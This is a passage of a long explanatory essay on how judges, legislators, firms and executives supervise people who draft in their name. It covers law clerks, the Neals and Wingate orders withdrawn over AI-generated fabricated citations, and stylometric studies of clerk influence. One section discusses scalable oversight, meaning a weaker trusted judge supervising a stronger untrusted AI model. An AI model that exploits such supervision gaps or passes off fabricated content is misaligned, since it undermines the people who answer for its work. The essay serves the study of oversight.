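# Delegated drafting: how judges, lawyers, executives and legislators supervise those who write in their name, and what carries over to AI drafters

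## What is a delegated drafting hierarchy, and why is it hard to control?

A delegated drafting hierarchy is a standing arrangement in which subordinates write texts that a superior issues under the superior's own name. Judges issue opinions that their clerks drafted, partners in law firms sign briefs that associates wrote, ministers send letters that officials composed, and legislators introduce bills written by staff lawyers or lobbyists. The principal is the person who issues the text and answers for it, and the drafter is the person who writes it. AI systems now do some of this writing, sometimes for principals who are less expert in the subject than the system.

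### One appeal, from assignment to signature

When a worker sues an employer in a US federal court, loses at trial and appeals, the case ordinarily goes to a panel of three judges. Each judge has a small staff, usually a secretary and four law clerks, according to *The Management of Staff by Federal Court of Appeals Judges* (Gulati and Posner, 2016), which draws on interviews with 75 such judges. A clerk is typically a recent law graduate who stays for a year.

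One clerk reads the briefs, which are the two sides' written arguments, and the record, which holds the pleadings, transcripts and evidence from the trial. The clerk then writes a bench memo that lays out the facts, issues and arguments and, if the judge wants a recommendation, recommends a result. The judges vote after hearing the lawyers argue or after reading the papers alone. Suppose they vote for the employer. One of them then takes on the opinion, the document that announces and explains the result.

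The Federal Judicial Center's *Law Clerk Handbook* describes the next steps. The clerk discusses the structure, rationale and result with the judge, does the research, works out which issues the court has to decide, makes an outline and writes. Some judges step in earlier. Georgetown Law's *In Chambers* (2025) gives the example of one who comments on the outline before the clerk starts the draft. The handbook also advises having a second clerk check the citations in the last version. Then the judge edits and signs.

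Few judges have described that last stage as frankly as Beverly Martin (2012), in *Another Judge's Views on Writing Judicial Opinions*. Martin, who sat on the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit, wrote the first draft in the cases that she thought most needed her. In the next tier of cases, a clerk wrote it. Martin assumed the draft was accurate about the record and the law, then questioned the clerk, often over several meetings, until she understood the case. She called the clerk her "teacher". If a draft reached the right result and read easily, she discussed it less because she did not have the time. Delegating drafts to clerks was common. In a 2013 study cited by Lat (2016) in *How Should a Judge Be*, 95 percent of the federal judges surveyed did so.

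### Who is really deciding

Martin could change any word of a draft or throw the whole thing out. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, call this right to decide formal authority. Real authority is effective control over what gets decided, and it tends to go to whoever has the information. A boss can always overrule a subordinate, but if the subordinate knows much more and wants roughly the same things, the boss usually won't, because her own uninformed choice could easily be worse. In their model, an uninformed boss does best to approve what the subordinate proposes.

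Aghion and Tirole call that rubber-stamping. The term is more useful in a slightly narrower sense, approving a draft without a check that could have led to its rejection. Neither the hours spent nor the number of edits is enough to show whether such a check took place. Chief Justice William Rehnquist confirmed that some of his published opinions were "relatively unchanged" from the clerk's draft (Rosenthal and Yoon 2011, *Judicial Ghostwriting*). That alone does not make him a rubber stamp, because he may have tested the drafts and found them good. A judge who spends an afternoon correcting punctuation but would never have rejected the draft is closer to one.

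A statement accompanying the US Supreme Court's refusal to hear *Schexnayder v. Vannoy* (2019) describes the extreme case, from a Louisiana state appeal court. In 2007 a court employee killed himself and left a note. It reportedly said that for 13 years no judge had reviewed the applications of prisoners who had no lawyer, and that staff prepared the rulings and judges signed them without looking at the papers. The Louisiana Supreme Court later approved a fresh review of hundreds of these filings, by judges from the same appeal court. If the note was right, the staff had all of the real authority over these applications during those years, although formal authority remained with the judges.

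### Outcome, reasons and wording

A principal who signs a text may vouch for the outcome (the employer wins), the reasons (why the employer wins), and the wording of those reasons. The principal can control one of these and lose control of the others.

Suppose the judge in the worker's appeal tells the clerk only that the employer wins. The clerk could write that the worker filed her claim too late, which matters to her and to other late filers. Or the clerk could write that the statute does not protect people in her kind of job, and trial courts across the circuit would then have to follow that reading. Either draft follows the judge's instruction. Todd Peppers, a political scientist quoted in Dane's *Law Clerks* (2020), worried that at the Supreme Court a justice picks the winner and the clerk often picks the legal reasoning, which may rest on a narrow jurisdictional ground or an elaborate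 new test. Rehnquist defended having clerks draft opinions, but he too held that a justice must keep control of the explanation as well as the result.

Now suppose the judge does set the reasons, and tells the clerk that the statute does not cover independent contractors. The clerk writes that it does not cover "anyone who sets her own hours". The judge, who was thinking about contractors, may not notice the phrase. Lawyers in a later case about an employee with a flexible schedule will quote it.

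Control can also fail when a judge reworks every sentence but keeps the clerk's choice of facts, precedents and order of argument. Richard Posner, a federal appeals judge, argued in *One Judge's Views* (2013) that whoever writes the first draft controls the final product more than the editor will realise. His reason was that writing is a way of finding things out. A person trying to justify a result in writing sometimes discovers that they can't. The Federal Judicial Center's *Judicial Writing Manual* likewise lists imposing intellectual discipline on the author among the functions of an opinion. If the clerk writes the opinion, the clerk gets most of that discipline.

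A judge can lose control of even the outcome. Lat relays Posner's scenario of a clerk who, drafting after the vote, finds a problem nobody had noticed. The clerk can admit to the judge that the earlier advice was wrong, or can write around the problem. If the clerk writes around it, the judge signs the result she voted for, though she might have voted the other way had she known.

Posner wrote his own opinions and wanted other judges to do the same, so he is hardly a neutral witness, and how much clerks affect results has to be measured. But if he is right that editors cannot perceive the influence of the first draft, judges' assurances that they remain in control are weak evidence against him.

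Some principals keep full control of the text. Milton Shadur, a trial judge in Chicago whom Dane discusses, said that he reworked each clerk's draft word by word and read every authority it cited. Whether others should go that far depends partly on where one thinks judicial reasoning happens. Dane does not find it credible that only the result matters, and observes that the opinion would then be an ornament and it would hardly matter who wrote it. For an appeals court, it is hard to disagree with Dane that the reasons matter, since later courts have to work from them.

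### The price of checking

Judges mostly rely on their clerks to read the record. Martin wrote that she was rarely the first to go through a record, and that when she did read one, her clerks told her which parts mattered most. So the drafter also steers the principal towards the evidence she would use to check the draft.

That would be harmless if drafters always wanted what their principals want and never made mistakes. Rosenthal and Yoon point out that clerks apply to all nine Supreme Court justices and are expected to accept the first offer, so a clerk may end up working for a justice with different politics. The clerk in Posner's scenario is just trying to avoid embarrassment. Mistakes are probably the more common problem. In *Law Clerks, Judicial Power, and the Code of Silence* (2018), a lawyer looking back on two clerkships was "quite sure" of having made some serious mistakes for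 lack of any legal experience. Confident mistakes and deliberate evasions can both look just like good work in a draft.

It is hard for a judge to solve this problem by checking the work herself, because there is so much of it. In the year to June 2012, each active judge on Martin's court took part in 723 decisions on the merits, about two a day with no days off. After a trial the record arrives in boxes, and in some death penalty cases it would fill a truck.

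Posner thought that judges exaggerate this burden. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg had said she lacked the time to write all her own opinions. Posner replied that she produced about 15 a year, and that first drafts at four hours each would take 60 hours, or 3 percent of a 2,000-hour working year. Martin answered that she could not begin to write until she understood what had happened in the case, and that the time went into finding this out. Her argument seems stronger for a court like hers, because Posner's four hours cover only the writing and his own court had fewer than half as many merits decisions per judge.

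The disagreement matters because delegation affects reading time and writing time differently. Suppose, for illustration, that a case takes 20 hours of reading and 10 hours of writing, and that editing a finished draft takes 4 hours.

| What the judge does | Judge's hours | Hours saved |
|---|---|---|
| Reads everything and writes the opinion | 30 | 0 |
| Edits the clerk's draft without reading the record | 4 | 26 |
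| Edits the clerk's draft and reads everything to check it | 24 | 6 |

A judge who delegates drafting to a clerk saves time mostly by skipping the reading she would need to do to catch the clerk's mistakes. A principal who checks a draft thoroughly therefore loses most of the time she saved, while one who doesn't check has to take the drafter's word. The better the drafter usually is, the more tempting it becomes to skip the check.

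Verification means checking a draft against outside sources or facts, not just reading it for plausibility, and it can be quick. Anyone can find out in minutes whether a cited case exists, but finding out that a draft leaves out a damaging page of testimony requires reading the testimony. Quick checks therefore catch fabrications far better than omissions.

People skip the easy checks too. In October 2026 the US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit threw out an injunction by Judge Henry Wingate and reassigned the case, after his orders had cited fabricated parties and quotations and a nonexistent case (Robinson, 2026, *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge's orders cite fabricated parties*). Wingate had signed the orders, and he lost charge of the case regardless of who drafted them.

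Martin responded by giving most of her attention to the hardest and most important cases. But she had to sort the cases quickly, before anyone had studied the record in depth, and she knew she sometimes sorted them wrongly. A case may look easy because of what the draft or memo leaves out.

### Legislatures, law firms and executive offices

Delegated drafting makes people most uneasy in courts, because the public expects judges to do their own reasoning. Yet a judge is unusually well placed to supervise. Judge and clerk are both lawyers, as Dane points out, and the judge could do the clerk's work if she had the time.

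Most legislators could not draft a statute themselves, because drafting is a specialised craft. Members of the US Congress leave it to their staff, committee lawyers and the professional drafters in the Office of Legislative Counsel, and lobbyists supply some of the language. Hardly anyone objects to the professional drafters, even though the wording of a statute is itself the law.

In a law firm, the associate drafts and the partner signs. Lat likens a judge's chambers to a small law firm, but a brief has a safeguard that a judge's draft lacks, because opposing counsel checks the brief for errors before the court rules.

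Executive offices work on a much larger scale. The US executive branch employs about four million people, by Dane's figures, and the heads of its departments cannot know most of what goes out in their names. Speechwriting for presidents goes back to Alexander Hamilton, who drafted George Washington's farewell address. The practice was once kept secret, but speechwriter is now a job title.

### AI drafters and scalable oversight

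An AI drafter is an AI system, now usually a large language model, that writes a text for a person to issue as their own. Law offices already use AI drafters, with mixed results. *AI led to mistakes in Nevada County criminal cases* (Johnson, 2026) reports that in August 2026 a California appeal court decided to appoint a judge to investigate how AI-based errors came about in four of the county's criminal cases. At issue is whether the district attorney should face sanctions. The office that filed the papers remains responsible for them, as it would for a clerk's draft.

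Researchers who study the supervision of AI use the term "scalable oversight" for the general problem of how people can supervise AI systems whose work they cannot fully judge unaided. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) quotes two standard definitions. The first, from 2016, concerns making good use of limited human oversight when training AI. The second, from 2022, concerns supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. Martin's situation, with two decisions a day, resembles the first problem. A legislator who cannot draft a statute but must sign off on one is closer to the second.

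The set-up that researchers commonly study resembles a judge's chambers. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes it as a weaker but trusted judge, who may be a human or another AI model, trying to get useful work out of a stronger model that the judge does not trust. Several techniques exist for this, and the field has made progress in limited settings. But *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* found no documented case of a leading AI company using these techniques in production, and identified no literature on how human oversight could keep up with large volumes of AI output. The main reason to study courts, legislatures and ministries is that they have had to keep up with large volumes of other people's drafts for generations. They are a weaker guide to the capability gap, the amount by which a drafter's skill or knowledge exceeds the principal's, because a clerk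 knows more than the judge about one case for a few months, while an AI drafter may know more about nearly every case it handles.

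## How do judges supervise the clerks who draft their opinions?

Justice Louis Brandeis thought that the public respected Supreme Court justices because they were "almost the only people in Washington who do their own work". Clerks did less of that work in his day. According to the histories that Rosenthal and Yoon draw on, clerks were stenographers in the late nineteenth century, legal assistants in the 1920s and something like law-firm associates from the 1950s. Each justice may now have four clerks, who handle the papers at nearly every stage of a case.

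### From petition to published opinion

A party that has lost in a lower court can file a petition for certiorari, which asks the Supreme Court to hear the case. When Rosenthal and Yoon wrote in 2011, the justices received more than 7,000 petitions a year and looked closely at 60 to 80 cases. Until 1972, each justice's chambers reviewed every petition on its own. That year the Court created the cert pool, in which the participating chambers divide the petitions among their clerks, and one clerk writes a memo on each petition for the whole pool. The average clerk reviewed 634 petitions in 1970 and 257 in 1972.

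The pool saves time by ending duplicate reading, but duplicate reading was also a check. If a clerk in one chambers missed the point of a petition, a clerk in another might see it. When a pool clerk misses it, the point is missing from the memo for every justice who relies on it. Some justices kept a separate check by staying out of the pool, as William Brennan and John Paul Stevens did, or by leaving it, as Samuel Alito did in 2008.

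The U.S. Supreme Court hears a case if at least four justices vote to take it. The two sides then file briefs, clerks write bench memos, and the justices hear argument. The justices then meet to vote with no clerks in the room. If the chief justice is in the majority, he chooses who will write the opinion. Otherwise, the most senior justice in the majority chooses. The chosen justice tells a clerk what the majority decided and why, and in most chambers the clerk writes the first draft. The justice edits the draft and circulates it to the other eight, who can join it, ask for changes before they join, or write separately.

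The table shows what a justice who relies heavily on clerks sees at each stage. Any justice can ask for more.

| Stage | What the justice sees | What only the clerk may have seen |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing cases | The pool memo, perhaps with notes by the justice's own clerk | The petition, the reply to it and the rulings below |
| Preparing for argument | The briefs and the bench memo | Most of the trial record, and precedents the memo leaves out |
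| Voting and assignment | The other justices' views at first hand | Nothing, because clerks do not attend |
| First draft | Nothing until the clerk hands it over | Arguments the clerk tried and dropped |
| Editing | The draft, and any source the justice looks up | The pages and cases behind each sentence |
| Circulation | The other justices' comments | Informal talk with clerks in other chambers |

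The vote is the only stage where the justice knows more than the clerk. The clerk has to learn the majority's reasons from the justice's account of the meeting where the justices vote, and if that account is vague, the clerk has to fill in the reasons.

Circulating a draft opinion to the other justices is a strong control, and a trial judge has nothing like it. Eight other chambers have prepared the same case from the same briefs, and the justices who lost the vote have good reason to look for mistakes. But they are more likely to find a bad argument than a misread page of testimony, since they too have mostly worked from briefs and memos. The choice of cases gets much less scrutiny. If a memo understates how strong a petition is, the Court may turn the petition down without any justice in the pool having read it, and the Court usually publishes no explanation that anyone could criticise.

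### How much justices hand over

Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote his opinions in longhand and used his clerks mainly as administrative assistants. William Douglas maintained that he wrote his own too. Edward Lazarus, a former clerk, thought that only John Paul Stevens and Antonin Scalia, among the justices he described in 1998, regularly took part in first drafts. Chief Justice William Rehnquist said his clerks did "the first draft of almost all cases". In his 2006 history of the clerks, Todd Peppers concluded that the justices of the Rehnquist Court had delegated more to their clerks than any other group of sitting justices.

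Most of this evidence is reputation and recollection, and people who worked at the Court do not always agree. Thurgood Marshall was known for relying heavily on his clerks. The legal scholar Mark Tushnet agreed that Marshall relied on them more than his colleagues did in his early years on the Court, but thought his practice was not very different from theirs. Statistical studies of the justices' prose, including Rosenthal and Yoon's, offer less personal evidence.

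A justice can meet Rehnquist's standard of controlling the explanation as well as the outcome at two points, when instructing the clerk and when reading the draft. The instructions matter because a justice who has already worked out why the losing side's best argument fails can notice when the draft answers it differently. If the justice has only told the clerk who wins, there is nothing to compare the draft with, and a good clerk's reasons will probably seem convincing.

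Harry Blackmun, who sat from 1970 to 1994, is the usual example of a justice who gave his clerks too much control. The historian David Garrow, whom Rosenthal and Yoon quote, concluded that Blackmun let his clerks control far more of his work than the 15 other justices from the previous half-century whose papers were open to the public. That is a serious finding, but it depends on what people wrote down and kept. A justice who talked with clerks in person would leave less trace of their influence than one who used memos.

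No Court procedure enforces Rehnquist's standard. Blackmun's colleagues had to vote for his majority opinions, but they were voting on the text and did not need to ask whether Blackmun or a clerk had thought of it.

### Judges who sign a party's text

Trial judges sometimes sign text written by the lawyers for one side, who have a much more obvious interest in the case than a clerk has. American judges often ask lawyers for proposed findings, which are draft statements of the facts that the judge can adopt. Appeal courts have therefore had to decide what it means when a judge copies these findings.

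In *Anderson v. Bessemer City* (1985), a trial judge wrote a short memorandum concluding, with reasons, that a city had refused to hire a woman because of her sex. The judge then asked the woman's lawyers to draft fuller findings, let the city object to the draft in detail, and issued a final version that differed from it. The US Supreme Court criticised judges for copying the winning side's findings word for word, because lawyers who know they have won may exaggerate. But it held that even copied findings are the judge's own, and that an appeal court may overturn them only if they are clearly erroneous.

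The facts of *Jefferson v. Upton* (2010) were much worse. A Georgia judge, hearing a condemned prisoner's challenge to his sentence, privately asked the state's lawyers to write the ruling. The prisoner's lawyers did not know and had no chance to respond. The judge signed the text unchanged, although it recounted evidence from someone who had never testified. The Supreme Court noted that it had never considered whether a judge may lawfully copy a ruling when one side drafts it in private, the other cannot answer, and the text suggests that the judge may not have read it. It sent the case back for the lower courts to consider whether the findings still deserved the deference that federal courts normally gave to state courts' factual findings.

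Canada's Supreme Court faced copying on a larger scale in *Cojocaru v. British Columbia Women's Hospital* (2013), a suit over a child's brain injury at birth. The trial judge's reasons ran to 368 paragraphs, and 321 of them came almost word for word from the plaintiffs' submissions. The court presumed that judges do their job with integrity, and held that copying alone does not rebut that presumption. A challenger has to show that a reasonable person, knowing all the circumstances, would conclude that the judge did not consider the issues and decide them independently. The trial judge had rejected some of the plaintiffs' arguments, which suggested that he had thought about them. The court overturned most of his findings of liability, but for ordinary legal errors rather than for the copying.

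The test in all three rulings is whether the judge made the decision, and who wrote the text is only weak evidence of that. Better evidence is that the judge recorded a decision before seeing the draft, that the other side had a chance to challenge the draft, or that the final version changed its substance. A mistake that any attentive reader would have caught is evidence that the judge did not make the decision.

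A clerk's draft seldom leaves evidence that the judge was in control. The parties cannot object to the draft because they never see it, and the judge's instructions and edits stay in chambers. The public therefore has to presume that the judge was in control. That presumption became harder to accept in the summer of 2025, when two federal trial judges had to withdraw orders containing mistakes that an attentive reader should catch.

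### The Neals opinion

On 30 June 2025 Julien Neals, a federal judge in New Jersey, refused to dismiss a suit by shareholders who accused the drug company CorMedix of lying about one of its products. Three weeks later a lawyer for CorMedix, Andrew Lichtman, sent the court a list of errors in his opinion, which ABA Journal's *Federal judge withdraws opinion after lawyer points out fake quotes* describes. Neals had cited three decisions as support for the shareholders, but in each one the court had dismissed a shareholder suit. He had also quoted phrases that do not appear in the decisions cited, and attributed statements to CorMedix that nobody had accused it of making.

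The three reversed outcomes all favoured the result that Neals reached. They were also harder to catch than an invented case, because someone had to open the decisions and see who won. Two of the citations were to real decisions and gave the right court and year, so anyone who checked only that the cases existed would have missed the errors. The third gave the wrong court and year.

Before Neals withdrew the opinion on 23 July, lawyers in another securities suit had cited it to their own judge. They agreed to withdraw the citation after their opponents pointed out some of the errors. Neals filed a corrected opinion in August (Konnath, 2025, *NJ Judge Files Corrected Version Of Error-Filled Opinion*).

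Senator Chuck Grassley, who chaired the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to ask both judges whether they had used AI. Neals (2025) replied in October that a law-school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research without permission and without telling anyone. Neals did not allow generative AI in research or drafting, but he had told his staff this only in person, not in writing. His chambers normally put each draft through several levels of review, including cite-checking software whose results the clerks verify. This time an early draft went onto the docket, the court's public file, without that review. Neals then put the ban in writing and tightened the review.

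### The Wingate order

On 20 July 2025, Judge Henry Wingate temporarily blocked a Mississippi law against diversity, equity and inclusion programmes in public schools and universities. Most of the errors in his order concerned the case in front of him. *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate* (Arrington, 2026) lists 11 plaintiffs who had never been parties, two defendants whom nobody had sued, and four phrases quoted from the law that are not in it. Wingate also relied on declarations from four people who do not appear in the record, and said without evidence that three universities had already cancelled programmes because of the law.

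Lawyers on both sides noticed the errors, according to the Magnolia Tribune. The state asked for a correction on 22 July, and the plaintiffs did not oppose it. The court replaced the order with a new version that still carried the 20 July filing date. Wingate refused the state's request to have both versions on the public file. ABA Journal's *'No further explanation is warranted' for TRO opinion with made-up allegations* reports that he called the errors clerical and wrote that "no further explanation is warranted". The public could still read the original only because the state had attached a copy to one of its motions.

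Replying to Grassley's questions, Wingate (2025) gave much the same account as Neals. A law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to compile public information from the docket, and an early draft had gone out without the usual review. Wingate called this "a lapse in human oversight".

A skipped review cannot fully explain the errors, because the corrected order still cited a nonexistent case, *Cousins v. School Board of City of Norfolk*, which it attributed to another federal appeals court. By then the state's lawyers had told the court that the order was unreliable, so there was good reason to check every line. The news site Mississippi Today publicly questioned the citation that same month, Robinson notes, and it was still there when the Fifth Circuit took up the case more than a year later. Neither judge's letter makes clear whether he had read the faulty draft himself before it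 went out. Anyone who compared Wingate's draft with the complaint would almost certainly have noticed the 11 extra plaintiffs.

Wingate maintained that the errors did not affect his "core legal reasoning". At the appeal hearing, according to Law360's *5th Circ. Judge Hints Court Order With AI Errors Can't Stand*, one of the judges asked how the panel could be confident that invented citations had not influenced the decision. That is hard to answer without provenance, a record of who or what wrote each part of a text and from which sources. Wingate knew that his clerk had used Perplexity, but in his letter he did not trace any particular sentence to it. In the end the panel also faulted his reading of Supreme Court precedents, a kind of mistake that judges can also make without AI.

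### Would the new checks have worked?

Wingate now requires a second law clerk to review every draft independently before it reaches him, and staff to print each cited case from the legal database Westlaw and attach it to the final draft. He did not announce a ban on AI. Printing the cases is a clever control that takes little effort, because nobody can print a case that does not exist. It would have caught *Cousins*, but not the false plaintiffs or the four missing declarations. Catching those required someone to compare the draft with the case file. Neals's reversed outcomes would also have got through unless somebody read the printouts.

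Neals's ban has a different weakness, since he already had one and his intern broke it. Putting the rule in writing makes it harder to misunderstand and makes discipline easier, but it doesn't help a judge find out when someone has ignored it. In Bloomberg Government's *Judges' AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* (2025), other judges and law professors argued that courts had more to gain from embracing AI. Both judges' cite-checking software already contained AI, so chambers that want to avoid it altogether would have to give up some standard tools.

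A simpler rule would have helped both judges, that no draft can reach the docket until a named person confirms that it was reviewed. Their existing reviews might have caught most of the errors if the drafts had gone through them. However much a second reader adds, that reader can't catch errors in a draft that skips review.

The parties' lawyers did the checking. They knew the record, and the losing side had a strong motive to look. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two Federal Judges Apologize For Issuing Opinions With AI Hallucinations* recommends that losing parties routinely check opinions, since this costs less than an appeal, and predicts that some judges who delegate heavily to clerks will not do the checks themselves. This is good advice for a drug company with a large law firm, but the Louisiana prisoners whose applications court staff reportedly decided for 13 years would have struggled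 to follow it because they had no lawyers.

### Rules for judges' own use of AI

The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025) issued interim guidance on AI on 31 July 2025, just after the two withdrawals. The office told Grassley that the guidance warns against delegating core judicial functions, such as deciding cases, to AI. It recommends that users independently verify everything an AI system produces, and reminds judges and anyone who approves the use of AI that they are accountable for the result. It also asks courts to consider which tasks to allow, and users to consider whether to disclose their use. Most of this is recommendation, and each court and judge decides the details.

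Judges have settled those details very differently. In December 2025 researchers at Northwestern University surveyed a random sample of 502 federal judges, and 112 replied. LawNext reports that 20.4 percent formally prohibited AI in their chambers, 17.6 percent discouraged it, 25.9 percent permitted it and 7.4 percent encouraged it. About a quarter had no official policy. In practice these categories overlap a lot. One judge who prohibited AI let clerks use it for research on Westlaw, and one who encouraged AI allowed it only within Westlaw or its rival Lexis, to summarise large amounts of material.

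Of the judges who replied, 61.6 percent had used at least one AI tool in their work, but only 22.4 percent did so weekly or daily. The most common use was legal research, at 30 percent. Only 1.8 percent said they used AI to draft orders, opinions or other documents for filing.

That last figure works out at two judges, too few for a reliable estimate of how many do it nationwide. The reported margin of error for the whole sample is about nine percentage points either way, but this covers only random sampling error. The 390 judges who did not answer may use AI more or less than those who did. Judges may also have been reluctant to admit using it two months after the Neals and Wingate letters became public. The survey provides almost no evidence about appeals courts, because only six appeals judges replied. Northwestern Engineering's *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools* gives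 the number in the sample as 51.

The 1.8 percent also leaves out AI use by staff, which is how AI text reached the docket in both 2025 cases. The researchers also asked judges what others in their chambers did, and 39.8 percent reported that staff used AI for legal research. But judges can report only what they know, and several were unsure. Neals would presumably have answered in June 2025 that nobody in his chambers used AI. His intern had used it for research, so a chambers that allows AI for research but forbids it for drafting is still at risk if nobody checks the research before it goes into a draft. One judge in the survey described a clerk who finished a memo and then, out of curiosity, had an AI system write one on the same question. Ten of the 11 cases it cited were fake, which the clerk could tell because she had already done the work herself.

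What should happen to a judge who signs such a text is still unsettled. The Fifth Circuit took the Mississippi case away from Wingate but did not sanction him. In New York, a bill introduced by State Senator Michelle Hinchey would make it professional misconduct for a judge to knowingly or recklessly include, rely on or adopt fabricated legal authority in a decision. Using AI would not in itself be misconduct, despite the misleading headline of Post Journal's *New bill aims to keep AI out of court opinions* (2026). Nor would good-faith differences of interpretation or trivial slips. The state's judicial conduct commission would have to weigh how many authorities were fabricated, whether they affected the result, and what verification procedures or training the judge had.

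The bill applies to the judge who signs, whoever did the drafting, which fits how courts have always treated clerks' work. But it is limited to "legal authority", which on an ordinary reading covers an invented case like *Cousins* but not an invented witness. The Fifth Circuit said the four people in Wingate's order "may not even exist". Made-up evidence can harm the people in a lawsuit at least as much as a made-up precedent, and outsiders would find it harder to spot because they would need the case file.

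## How much do law clerks change what courts decide?

Lawyers could catch the errors in the 2025 orders because they were plainly false, but a summary of a case can be accurate in every line and still favour one side. In 1957 William Rehnquist, a young lawyer in Phoenix who had recently clerked for Justice Robert Jackson, accused the Supreme Court's clerks of writing summaries like that. He wrote in a news magazine that most of his fellow clerks were on the political left and showed "extreme solicitude" towards Communists and others accused of crimes. According to Peppers and Zorn (2008), *Law Clerk Influence on Supreme Court Decision Making*, he worried that liberal clerks, through poor research and "unconscious slanting" of their memos on petitions, might be leading conservative justices to pick the cases the clerks wanted heard.

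Other former clerks attacked the article in public, and Marquette Law School (2015) reports that Justice Felix Frankfurter orchestrated their response. Rehnquist retreated a little and wrote that the dispute "must await a thorough, impartial study" (Liptak, *Influence on the Supreme Court Bench Could Be an Inside Job*, 2008). But he had never claimed that clerks could change the result once the Court had agreed to hear a case. He thought it absurd that an eminent lawyer in middle age or older would drop his own views because "a stripling clerk just graduated from law school tells him to" (quoted in Bonica, Chilton and colleagues, *Legal Rasputins?*, 2019).

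Rehnquist was still worried about the memos when he was chief justice. In 1996 he heard that clerks in different chambers were swapping petitions and insisted that they stop, presumably so that no clerk could take a politically charged case and slant the recommendation. Justice Harry Blackmun had his staff mark each pool memo with the name of the appeals judge its author had worked for.

Rehnquist therefore held that clerks sway the choice of cases but not the votes. Artemus Ward and David Weiden, who wrote a history of the clerks, broadly agreed with him. The New York Sun's *Clerks Acquire More Influence Over Supreme Court* reports their finding that clerks had the most influence over which cases the Court hears and the least over outcomes. Ward and Weiden acknowledged that former clerks, who supplied much of their evidence, may exaggerate their own importance. Statistical researchers have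 mostly studied the opinions and votes, which are public, rather than the choice of cases.

### Counting small words

The subject of a text largely determines how often words like "contract" or "racehorse" appear in it. It has much less effect on how often "the", "which" and "also" appear. Linguists call these function words, and each writer tends to use them at fairly steady rates. In 1964 the statisticians Frederick Mosteller and David Wallace used those rates to conclude that James Madison, not Alexander Hamilton, had probably written the disputed *Federalist Papers*.

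Rosenthal and Yoon used function words to look for signs that several people had written one justice's opinions. They counted 63 of them in each majority opinion. Suppose "which" makes up 1 percent of all the words in a justice's opinions. A 4,000-word opinion should then contain about 40. If it contains 60, someone else may have had a hand in it, although one odd count proves little. So Rosenthal and Yoon combined all the counts into a single score:

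V = [sum of (c − e)² ÷ e] ÷ [63 × (K − 1)]

Here c is the number of times a word appears in one opinion, e is the number expected, and K is the number of opinions the justice wrote. The sum runs over every word and every opinion, with all the other words counted together as a 64th "word". A score near 1 would mean that the opinions differ no more than random draws from one fixed mix of words. Higher scores mean less uniform writing.

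To check the score, they calculated it for two appeals judges who write their own opinions, Richard Posner and Frank Easterbrook. Both scored lower than any justice then on the Court, and their scores hardly changed from year to year. The Court's overall score rose from 2.59 in the 1920s, under Chief Justice William Howard Taft, to 3.56 under Rehnquist. Most of the rise came after 1950, when clerks were taking on more of the drafting.

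The scores for individual justices are much less convincing. The table lists some of them alongside reports from historians and former clerks about who wrote the first drafts.

| Judge | Usual writer of first drafts | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Oliver Wendell Holmes | Holmes | 1.78 |
| Sherman Minton | Clerks | 2.31 |
| Frank Easterbrook | Easterbrook | 2.42 |
| Richard Posner | Posner | 2.60 |
| William Rehnquist | Clerks | 3.01 |
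| John Paul Stevens | Stevens | 3.30 |
| Harold Burton | Burton | 3.69 |
| Harry Blackmun | Clerks | 3.70 |
| Sandra Day O'Connor | Clerks | 3.85 |

Burton and Minton served together in the 1950s. According to Peppers and Zorn, Burton wrote his own drafts and Minton had his clerks write them, yet their scores suggest the reverse. Rosenthal and Yoon acknowledge that some people write less uniformly than others, and that a clerk may imitate the justice's style or the justice may edit out the clerk's. They also found that three justices had lower scores in their dissents than in their majority opinions, and could not explain why. One possible reason is that colleagues ask for changes to a majority opinion before they join it, so its wording would reflect more people than the justice and the clerk.

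### Clerks who write like their judge

Easterbrook's one exception to his rule is to let each clerk draft a single opinion, usually near the end of the clerk's year. Bodwin, Rosenthal and Yoon (2012), in *A Statistical Approach to Judicial Authorship*, tried to identify these opinions among the ones he had published, and he agreed to tell them afterwards which ones clerks had drafted.

They built a detector that used function words, rarer words, punctuation and patterns among the 100 most common words. To test it, they planted an opinion by one of Easterbrook's fellow judges among his own for each year. The detector then ranked each year's opinions from least to most like him. Random guessing would put the planted opinion at the 50th percentile on average. The detector put it at about the 26th, and in eight of the 26 years it ranked the planted opinion as the least like him.

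The detector placed the clerks' drafts at about the 45th percentile, barely better than guessing. The researchers suspected they had trained it on the wrong thing, so they retrained it on half of the clerks' drafts. It then placed the other half at about the 40th percentile, an improvement small enough to be due to chance.

Easterbrook's clerks had months to learn his style, and he edited their drafts heavily. Whichever mattered more, their first drafts left almost no trace in the wording of his opinions. When Posner himself was a clerk to Justice William Brennan, Brennan let him and his co-clerk draft opinions because they could mimic Brennan's voice, the co-clerk recalled.

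A uniform style is therefore weak evidence that a judge wrote alone, and even weaker evidence that judge and clerk agree. Bodwin and colleagues suggest that clerks who try hard to write like Easterbrook may also have learned to think like him, but they measured only style.

### A new voice every year

Most Supreme Court clerks stay for one year, so a justice whose clerks do the writing should sound a little different each year. Carlson, Livermore and Rockmore (2016) tested this in *A Quantitative Analysis of Writing Style on the U.S. Supreme Court* by comparing each justice's use of function words in one year with that justice's use of them in all other years. Justices with more clerks were less consistent, even after the researchers allowed for how much each justice wrote and for gradual change over time.

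Meanwhile, the writing of the Court as a whole became more uniform within each year. Clerks could explain both trends. They come from a handful of law schools and are about the same age, so they may write more like one another than nine justices of different generations would. The researchers used a computer to find when the trend in the Court's uniformity changed, and the result was 1926, not long after clerks began to do more than take dictation.

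However, the dates do not fit perfectly, because the number of clerks predicted a justice's inconsistency only until about 1940, before most justices had clerks write their first drafts. Carlson and colleagues suggest that one more clerk makes less difference once a chambers has several. They also accept that they cannot fully separate the effect of clerks from the effects of everything else that changed over the century.

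They describe one study with the opposite result, an unpublished 2014 paper by Ian Sulam. Sulam used clerks' pool memos to identify each clerk's writing style, then tested whether opinions looked more like the clerk's work or the justice's. Nearly all looked more like the justice's. But his sample of each justice's style included opinions from the previous term, which earlier clerks may have drafted, so the test was biased towards that result.

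Clerks probably write much of the modern Court's text, judging by the word counts and what former clerks and justices have said. But the word counts cannot show whether any case would have come out differently without the clerks.

### From wording to votes

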